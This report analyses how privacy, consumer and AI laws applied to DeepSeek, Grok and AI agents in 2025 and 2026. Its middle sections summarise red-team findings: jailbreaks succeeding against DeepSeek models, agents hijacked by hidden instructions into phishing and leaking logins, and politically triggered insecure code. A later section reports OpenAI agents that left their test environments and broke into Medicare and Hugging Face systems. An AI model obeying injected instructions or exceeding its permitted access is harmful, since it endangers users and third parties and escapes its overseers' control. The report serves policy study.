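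The European Commission proposed larger changes in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. Information would no longer be personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, and a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reported.

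Member states at first rejected both ideas. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a draft of 15 April 2026 in which they explicitly opposed Article 88c. But on 21 October the Council, made up of the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position that kept the existing definition of personal data and brought back the rule on AI as Article 88bis.

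According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new article would let a company rely on legitimate interest instead of consent when it develops or runs an AI model. People would keep the right to object. The Council also added an article on pseudonymised data that broadly follows the *EDPS v SRB* ruling.

noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) contains the harshest criticism. The group reads Article 88bis as an automatic permission that puts AI companies' profits above people's rights, even for those who have never used an AI service. Cornelißen takes a calmer view, pointing out that legitimate interest always requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected, and that the new article keeps this requirement.

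Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, and companies already rely on legitimate interest for training. The Garante let OpenAI choose that ground in 2023. But noyb is probably right about the practical effect, because a regulator would find it harder to rule that a company's interest in training is outweighed once legislators had named AI training as an acceptable use.

The group's account of the politics is less reliable. It wrote that Germany had supported the text, but Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's reported objections included the lack of an impact assessment and weak protection for trade secrets, so its vote does not show that it opposed AI training on personal data.

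The proposed exception for sensitive data could matter more. The GDPR prohibits using information about health, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. Text gathered from the open web almost certainly contains such items, so on a strict reading much of today's AI training in Europe is unlawful.

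Under the Council's version, sensitive data could remain in training material only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to filter the data out of the model's answers, as OpenAI already does with facts it cannot correct, and keep it from third parties. That rule would be realistic for a hosted service, but it is hard to see how the maker of an open-weight model could comply, since publishing the model passes any data remaining in it to third parties.

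Neither change is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then have to agree on a final text. If the final text keeps Article 88bis, regulators will have less room to object to training in general. But the article would not remove the duties to inform people and cooperate with regulators, which the Garante mostly relied on against DeepSeek.

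## Model behaviour that data protection law does not reach

Most of the faults that testers found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 had little to do with facts about identifiable people. The models helped with dangerous requests, followed attackers' instructions, repeated Chinese government positions and wrote unsafe code. Even a regulator that treated R1's weights as personal data could have done little about most of these faults. A few put personal data at risk indirectly, so each fault needs to be checked against the law separately.

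### The American government's tests

The broadest tests came from CAISI, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST summarised them in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran the weights itself, so the results do not reflect any filters on DeepSeek's website.

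One test combined openly malicious requests with a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, while the American models responded to 8%.

A request like this is personal data if DeepSeek stores it with the user's account, but instructions for making a weapon are not about any person. The GDPR regulates how long DeepSeek may keep the request and whom it may share it with, but not whether the chatbot should have answered.

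In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, leaked login details, and downloaded and ran malware.

Data protection law does apply when an AI agent leaks personal data. Suppose a dental practice in Milan connects an agent to its mailbox, and a malicious email makes the agent forward patients' messages to a stranger. The practice is the controller, and Article 32 of the GDPR requires it to keep those messages secure. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could fine the practice and order it to disconnect the agent.

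Article 32 would probably not apply to DeepSeek if the practice ran its own copy of the model, because the article binds controllers and the processors that work for them, and a company that only publishes weights is neither. A recital says that makers of products "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design them, but a regulator cannot enforce that.

The third finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Such claims, like the chatbot's answer about the Senkaku Islands, are rarely about an identifiable person, so the GDPR's duty of accuracy seldom applies.

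This result needs some caution, because CAISI was looking for Chinese propaganda on the instructions of a government that calls China an adversary, and it did not test whether the American models had slants of their own. The problem also extends beyond DeepSeek. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in Nature, included two audits in which commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English.

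### Questions about Chinese politics

Independent researchers have measured refusals more carefully. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it had blocked.

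When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the American models. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the main points of the correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu ran two checks on whether DeepSeek was just worse at such questions or had been trained on different text. On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. The Chinese models also refused less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Both results are consistent with the Chinese government having caused the refusals but, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, don't prove it.

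Chinese law gives developers a motive to make their models refuse political questions. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM, a Chinese model in the study that predates the rules, refused only 10% of the questions. When R1 came out, Chinese law therefore already controlled what a chatbot could say about politics, while Italy's privacy regulator had only rules about data.

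Those rules are of little help against political refusals, because a refusal to discuss a protest contains no personal data and the GDPR gives nobody a right to an answer. The GDPR can cover false answers about named people, but only if those people are alive. One Chinese model in the study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Liu died in 2017, so the GDPR does not protect him. A living dissident could complain, but would face the same difficulties as Holmen did with ChatGPT.

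### Code for a customer in Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a less obvious effect of politics on R1. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 programming tasks. The researchers added a few irrelevant words to the model's instructions about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They used 121 versions of the wording and ran each task five times with each version, so every model received 30,250 prompts.

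When the prompt had no added words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, which CrowdStrike considered a good result. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

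Another language model scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also checked. Random scoring errors would not create a difference between Tibet and other places, but a scoring model affected by the political words could, and CrowdStrike does not report testing for this. The company also sells security products. Still, the experiment was large, and CrowdStrike published its full list of added phrases, so others can repeat it.

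CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association then affected unrelated work. If so, DeepSeek may not have known about the fault.

In another test, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data without logging in. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the task, the result had severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

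In Europe, that website's operator would have seriously breached the GDPR, since a membership list of Uyghurs reveals people's ethnic origin, which the law treats as sensitive. The regulator would hold the operator responsible, even though the operator had relied on R1's code. The GDPR gives the operator no claim against DeepSeek for bad code, because DeepSeek never handled the members' data.

### Later DeepSeek models

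DeepSeek has replaced all the models in these tests. Its list of releases includes V3.2 in December 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026, the full release of V4 Pro in August, and an update to V4.1 Flash on 17 October 2026.

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* calls it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, about eight months behind the best American models. It cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. The 2026 evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it does not show whether V4 Pro is better at resisting hijacking or less likely to repeat state narratives.

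Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Their requests differed from CAISI's, so the figures do not show that the safeguards have worsened since R1-0528, but they give no sign of improvement either.

The 2025 scores are therefore out of date for anyone using DeepSeek's own service, but they remain accurate for anyone still running an old downloaded copy of R1, because its weights have not changed.

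### Impact assessments, fairness and security

A defender of privacy law could object that the GDPR covers more than leaks and privacy notices. Its duties to assess risks, treat people fairly and keep data secure are broad, and a determined regulator might use them to influence what a chatbot does.

Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". That phrase covers more than privacy, and a recital mentions discrimination, fraud and physical harm. If a high risk remains after the assessment, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. A regulator could therefore ask DeepSeek what it had done to stop its chatbot from helping someone build a bomb.

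The GDPR covers only risks that come from the use of personal data, and bomb instructions are just as dangerous when DeepSeek holds no data about the person who asked for them. A regulator could reject a careless risk assessment and even stop the service until DeepSeek wrote a better one. But the GDPR contains no standard for the answers themselves, so it does not distinguish a model that responds to 94% of malicious requests from one that responds to 8%.

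The fairness requirement has a similar limit. Article 5 requires companies to use data fairly "in relation to the data subject", the person whose data it is. If a chatbot gave people different political answers because of what it knew about them, a regulator would have a good argument that this was unfair. Most of R1's refusals are built in for everybody, so it is hard to argue that they use a particular person's data unfairly.

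The security duty is the most useful of the three. It clearly covers an agent that hands over a user's password, and it would apply to DeepSeek directly if the agent ran on DeepSeek's own service. But the Garante's order cited this duty only because DeepSeek's servers were in China.

Privacy regulators can control who uses a chatbot, but an age gate like ChatGPT's does not change the answers adults get. A regulator that has blocked a service also has bargaining power, and a company that wants to return might agree to changes the law does not require.

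The defence therefore holds for security but only partly for impact assessments. The table shows where each law could apply in the EU.

| Behaviour | Are personal data involved? | Possible GDPR basis | Other law that could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or crime | Only in the user's request | Impact assessment, weakly | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models; criminal law against the user |
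| Hijacked agent leaks logins or messages | Yes | Security duty of whoever runs the agent | Cybersecurity and product liability law |
| State narratives | Rarely | Accuracy, if the claim is about a living person | Very little; governments can refuse to buy the model |
| Refusals on political topics | Rarely | Almost none | Very little, except consumer law if the seller hides the limits |
| Insecure code | Not in the code, but often in the finished program | Security duty of the program's operator | Product liability and cybersecurity law |
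| Invented answers on general subjects | Only in the user's question | None for the answer | Consumer law |
| False statements about real people | Yes | Accuracy and correction | Defamation law |

### Copies on other people's machines

Everything in the GDPR column becomes harder to use against DeepSeek once someone else runs the model. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud platform on 29 January 2025, the day before the Garante's order, and Amazon offered it to its cloud customers a day later. An Italian company could have built a product on R1 that week without sending any data to China.

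The Garante's order did not bind Microsoft, Amazon or that Italian company. To stop them, the Garante would have needed a separate case against each, based on that company's own breaches. A well-run host might have committed none. It could publish a proper privacy notice in Italian, keep all the data in Europe, and still offer a model that avoided questions about the Tiananmen massacre.

Part of DeepSeek's censorship disappears when the model runs outside the company's service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own programming interface on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. For some, the interface returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. That message came from the service around the model, so a copy on a laptop would not produce it.

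Other refusals are built into the model's weights. CrowdStrike ran R1 without any filter and found that it refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes R1 planned the code completely in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. *R1dacted* (2025) studied this kind of censorship using 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, and found that V3 censored only about 13% of them. Most of V3's censored answers were stock praise of China, and the few outright refusals mainly concerned Tiananmen.

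The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so the comparison could not reveal topics that only V3 avoids. Still, the large difference suggests that R1 acquired much of its censorship during the training that turned V3 into R1.

Smaller models trained on R1's answers can inherit this behaviour too. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, looked for the subjects that one such model, with 70 billion parameters, would refuse to discuss. These include national leaders, the Communist Party and breaches of Chinese law, though the list is rough and some entries make no sense. CrowdStrike found that a model of the same kind often wrote even less secure code than R1 when the prompt contained political words.

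People who hold a copy can also change it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions that R1 avoided. That was a quicker remedy for political censorship than any regulator had. But CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* points out that users can also alter the safety mechanisms, so another developer could just as easily remove the refusals that protect people. Struppek and colleagues stress that DeepSeek cannot patch such copies.

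Governments can still keep copies off their own equipment, as the US Department of Energy did, according to the University of Idaho's reading of its rules. A much broader US order followed in 2026.

The Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It could therefore bar these agencies from using an American program that runs R1 on an American server, though private companies and individuals may still use it.

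Most of the department's reasons concerned data reaching China, which running the model locally prevents. But Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the department also warned that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order's release date is 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies may apply for exceptions if they show a compelling need.

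The scope of such a ban is hard to determine. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the order leaves unclear whether it covers models adapted from DeepSeek's or models trained on DeepSeek's answers, and they mention Nvidia's Nemotron models in this connection. An American model might have learned some of R1's behaviour without containing any of its weights, and an agency buying it might have no way to tell.

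### A consumer authority and the invented answers

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, addressed hallucinations directly. In June 2025 it began investigating the same two DeepSeek companies that the Garante's order covered, because it suspected they had not warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* gives the legal basis as Articles 20, 21 and 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, on unfair commercial practices.

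Under consumer law, an invented court case or a wrong dose of medicine matters if the seller has misled customers about how far they can trust the product. The AGCM therefore did not have to establish whose data was involved, prove that any particular answer was false, or decide whether a model contains personal data.

This time DeepSeek negotiated, and the AGCM accepted its commitments and made them binding. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported the end of the case on 5 January. The AGCM made no finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) confirms that it imposed no fine.

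DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. They include a permanent banner in Italian below the text box, telling users to "always verify the accuracy of the responses", and clearer warnings before people register or buy anything. In the commitment that most directly concerns the model, DeepSeek promised to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, although AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) acknowledges that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The press release sets no target for the number of errors, so it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had broken this promise.

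A warning is a modest result, and the EDPB's ChatGPT task force had thought it insufficient for false statements about real people. DeepSeek had to do less under consumer law, but that law covered the chatbot's errors on any subject.

The outcome also left two Italian regulators treating DeepSeek in opposite ways. In January 2026, the Garante's order against DeepSeek was still in force while the AGCM was settling how the chatbot should warn its Italian users. DeepSeek would also find it much harder to repeat its claim that it had not entered the Italian market, because it had agreed to put Italian warnings on its service.

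The banner appears only on DeepSeek's own websites and apps, so a company that offers R1 under another name does not have to show it. The AGCM could open a separate case against that company, and it has already dealt with a similar one. On 30 April 2026 it announced commitments from the French developer Mistral and from the company behind NOVA AI, which gives users access to several chatbots through one interface. NOVA AI had to add its own warnings and explain that it only passes on other chatbots' answers. If someone runs R1 on their own laptop, there is no seller for the AGCM to pursue.

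## 2026: who acts first now that other laws are in force

The first big test of 2026 involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that regulators already knew. Around the turn of the year, people used it to make sexualised images of real people, reportedly including children, and to share them on Musk's social network X. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women, according to Computer Weekly.

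In 2024, Ireland's regulator stopped X from training Grok on public posts, so Grok was not a sudden release like ChatGPT or DeepSeek. But the images spread within days, and by then several governments had laws aimed at harmful online content.

### Online safety regulators go first

| Date in 2026 | Body | Law or stated purpose | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Gave X until 9 January to explain itself |
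| 8 January | Italy's Garante | GDPR | Published a warning to users of deepfake tools |
| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Protecting the public from fake pornography | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| By 12 January | Malaysia | Stopping sexually explicit deepfakes | Moved to restrict Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation of X |
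| 3 February | The UK's data protection authority, the ICO | Data protection law | Opened an investigation of X and xAI |

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, as Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reported. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced the block to protect "women, children, and the wider community", according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026). Ang's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (2026) describes the two governments as the first in the world to act against Grok's deepfakes. They were the first to restrict Grok, but not the first to take regulatory action, since Ofcom had written to X five days before the Indonesian block.

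The British law was much slower to produce an order. Ofcom first has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision, hear the company's reply and reach a final decision, which typically takes months. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). Only a court can order internet providers to block a website, and Ofcom describes the legal bar as high because of the effect on free expression.

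The companies changed Grok before any regulator finished an investigation. On 8 January, three days after Ofcom's letter and two days before Indonesia's block, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. By 15 January X had told the public that Grok's account could no longer make intimate images of people. *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026) reports that X also assured the Indonesian ministry it would act against accounts that misused the chatbot. So many governments objected in the same fortnight that the change cannot be credited to any one of them.

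### What privacy law could add

The Online Safety Act left a large gap because it covers only services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate images that people shared on X, but it concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026).

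The ICO investigated how xAI had developed Grok as well as how the chatbot worked in use. It examined whether the companies had handled personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The ICO could examine the model's behaviour because a fake nude of a real person is information about that person. Most of the faults that testers found in DeepSeek's models did not involve information about real people, so privacy regulators had no similar grounds to examine them.

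In Britain data protection law came last, 29 days after Ofcom's first letter, but it potentially covered more of the chatbot's workings. Parliament also extended the criminal law to fill part of the gap, making it an offence from 6 February to create intimate images of adults without their consent, or to request them, even if nobody shared the result.

The European Commission had the main role under the EU's content rules, the Digital Services Act, and Ireland's online safety regulator was already discussing Grok with it in early January, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). The Act suited Grok better than it had suited DeepSeek because X distributed the images.

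### Why Italy blocked Clothoff but not Grok

The Garante adopted its warning on 18 December 2025, a week before the period that AI Forensics studied, so it was not responding to the January wave. The official gazette published it on 8 January, in the middle of the scandal. Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* described it as a warning to users and providers of AI tools, including Grok.

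The legal text, Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026), is narrower. The Garante used its GDPR power to warn about probable future breaches, telling people and companies that making fake media from someone's real voice or image, without a legal ground and without informing that person, would probably break the regulation. The warning is addressed to users of the tools that make such media. In its reasoning, the Garante also reminds the makers of these tools to design them with data protection in mind, but it does not order any changes or name any product.

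Even this warning may not apply to some users, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it on their own phone could try to rely on that exception, though this would be much harder after posting the picture on X.

Three months earlier the Garante had been far tougher on Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. On 1 October 2025 it provisionally restricted the use of personal data by the app's operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands. The European Audiovisual Observatory calls this order a precedent for requiring generative AI services to have safeguards in proportion to the risks they create.

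The difference between the two cases is probably mostly due to where the companies had offices. Clothoff's operator was based on a Caribbean island, so the Garante could act alone, as it had against OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. X has its European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's regulator is the lead authority, and the Garante said it was working with that regulator. Article 66 of the GDPR would have let the Garante impose an urgent restriction in Italy for up to three months, but the Garante would have had to justify bypassing the lead authority. It also mattered that Clothoff existed to undress people, while Grok had many other uses.

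The Garante's position on generative AI weakened in other ways during 2026. In March the court in Rome annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI. Italy had also given its cybersecurity agency the power to punish breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, although data protection authorities had wanted a leading role.

In July Pasquale Stanzione presented the authority's work for 2025 to the Chamber of Deputies, and Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* noted that many of the measures concerned AI. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026) opens its account of the year with the DeepSeek order and lists Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff among the tools covered by the deepfake warning. The board adopted 807 decisions in 2025, so emergency orders against chatbots and image apps were a tiny part of its work.

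The Garante sent prosecutors 65 reports of possible crimes in 2025, up from 16 in 2024. Of the 65, 54 concerned sexually explicit images or videos shared without consent, though the Garante does not say how many were AI-generated. It restricted DeepSeek and Clothoff in 2025 but does not appear to have imposed a similar restriction on a new chatbot in 2026.

### A new DeepSeek model and no new order

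DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next main model, in April 2026 and the full V4 Pro in August. No privacy regulator appears to have issued an order about either.

Italy needed no new order to cover V4, because the Garante's 2025 order applies to the use of personal data in connection with the DeepSeek service, whichever model it runs. In the rest of Europe and in South Korea, DeepSeek had already fixed the breaches that were easiest to prove, so a regulator that wanted to restrict V4 would have needed a harder case, such as Berlin's argument about data transfers to China.

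V4 was also less of a surprise than R1, because it trailed the best American models. Regulators had reacted in 2025 to a sudden rise in users, which a better model does not necessarily cause.

Ireland's regulator would normally lead any GDPR case about a Europe-wide release from large American companies such as OpenAI and Google, because both have Irish subsidiaries. Italy's Garante, which stopped ChatGPT on its own authority in 2023, could now do the same to a new version only through the GDPR's urgent procedure.

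### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026 the danger came from AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In July OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

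That delay matters for any comparison of speed. The Garante could act on DeepSeek in three days because the app and its privacy policy were public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned what its agent did in June by reading a policy or opening an app.

Under the GDPR, a controller that learns of a personal data breach must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours. Australian law requires an organisation to notify the country's privacy commissioner of a breach that is likely to cause serious harm. These duties fall first on the organisation that held the data, which in this case was the victim of the attack. They do not clearly oblige an AI company to report that its agent has broken into somebody else's system.

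In Australia, the government responded publicly rather than the privacy commissioner. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and ministers began planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The privacy commissioner does not appear to have issued a public order against OpenAI. If the agent saw little personal information, as the prime minister's description suggests, the commissioner may have had little to act on.

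In Europe, the first known questions came from the European Commission. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

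The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these incidents. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. But the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test stopped being a laboratory exercise once the agents reached a real company's servers. The AI companies could reply that they never intended to test anything there.

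The GDPR contains no general exemption for testing AI. If an agent copied personal data from a European company's server, a regulator could ask the agent's maker what it did with the data and which security measures had failed. The maker would probably argue that it was not a controller because it had not decided to collect the data. The regulator could answer that the maker chose to run the agent, gave it tools and kept its logs. No authority appears to have decided this point, but a regulator could pursue it under the GDPR even if the AI Act's research exclusion applied.

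### What the new AI laws allow in three days

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can go well beyond a data protection order by requiring a company to withdraw the model itself, whether or not the model contains personal data. That would include weights offered for download, although copies people had already downloaded would remain on their computers.

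Suppose an unknown foreign company released a free chatbot on a Monday and it topped the European app charts by Wednesday. The Commission could immediately ask the company for documents. It could evaluate the model only after consulting a board of the member states' representatives, and only if the documents were insufficient or it needed to investigate risks to the EU as a whole.

Before restricting the model, the Commission would normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can skip that step in urgent cases, so an order within three days is possible, but it would have to defend its claims that the case was urgent and that there was a breach. A warning from the act's panel of independent scientists could help to start an investigation, but the Commission would still have to defend both claims.

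The easiest breach to prove, failing to appoint an EU representative, may also be missing under the AI Act. The act requires foreign makers of general-purpose models to appoint one, much as the GDPR does, but it exempts makers of free, open-source models unless the model poses a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations, and R1 was probably below that threshold. A small company that released a model like R1 today under an open licence might therefore not need a representative under the AI Act, while the GDPR would still require one for its chatbot.

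South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and sets safety duties for the models trained with the most computing power. The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than the PIPC can impose under the data protection law. The government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

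The Korean act also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but its thresholds are based mainly on the previous year's business. One is an average of a million daily users in South Korea over three months. DeepSeek had fewer than 200,000 daily users there at its peak, and in January 2025 it had not been in the market the year before. A company whose chatbot becomes famous overnight would probably escape this duty until the following year, so the PIPC would again be more likely to obtain quick changes.

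Japan's AI law lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law provides no penalties and no power to block a service. The data protection act allows binding orders, so it would still give Japanese officials more power over a foreign chatbot company.

| Law | Who acts | Possible within three days of a surprise release | Main obstacle |
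|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any national authority, if the company has no EU office | Stop the service from using people's data | Needs evidence of a breach, and does not reach downloaded weights |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Request documents, or restrict the model in an urgent case | The company's right to respond, and proof of a breach or serious risk |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Request documents and begin an inquiry | Must find a breach before ordering a stop |
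| Japan's AI law | National government | Ask questions and give advice | No binding orders |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Demand information | Many chatbots are outside the act, and only a court can block a service |

By early December 2026, regulators had used only the GDPR to issue an order of this kind against a newly popular chatbot. It was too early to conclude that they would never use the AI laws this way, because those laws had not been in force for long and no unknown company had repeated DeepSeek's rise since the Commission's powers began.

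### An American order after 18 months

The United States still had no federal privacy regulator to issue such an order. On 28 January 2025, the day the Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek, the White House confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing the company's model, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order to civilian agencies is dated 24 July 2026, almost 18 months later.

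EconoTimes calculated in *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) that DHS took another 87 days to file the notice that made the order public.

The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers and remove their products. A council of agencies first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, whereas the Garante's board needed no recommendation from another body. The government issued its first public order under the law only in September 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

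DHS gave reasons that a privacy regulator would recognise. It wrote that creating a DeepSeek account gives the company personally identifiable information and may let it "digitally fingerprint" users, meaning identify them by the characteristics of their devices. It also warned that prompts typed by officials or contractors could send sensitive data to China. The department feared that the data could yield "actionable intelligence on US persons and/or government programs", as quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026).

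According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite a congressional report, a security company's analysis that found critical flaws in the iPhone app, and DeepSeek's privacy policy, which the Garante had also relied on.

Yet DHS did not have to show that DeepSeek had broken any law, and it did not tell DeepSeek what changes would end the ban. The order also did not restrict Americans' personal use of DeepSeek, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Ordinary users whose devices DeepSeek might fingerprint gained only the information in the order.

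The order goes further than the device bans of early 2025 mainly by covering other companies' products. For example, it could require the Treasury to remove a program that an American firm runs on R1 in Virginia, or to ask for an exception.

It is uncertain how much further the words "developed using DeepSeek implementations" extend the ban. Woollacott reads it as covering any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models, which could include an accounting program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) stays closer to the order's wording. Under Woollacott's broader reading, an agency would need to know how each of its suppliers writes software, and many suppliers could not provide that information.

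Federal rules published in the eCFR allow such orders to bind private companies only as contractors or subcontractors to federal agencies, so the firm in Virginia could keep selling its program to a bank. The order also excludes civilian agencies' national security systems. Bot Mutiny reports that a law passed in December 2025 had already dealt with DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems.

Agencies had to comply immediately or seek an exception. They had 60 days from the order's issue to apply to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, citing a reason such as the effect on an essential task. DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. DHS encouraged but did not require agencies to watch their network traffic and tighten controls against data leaks until the products were gone.
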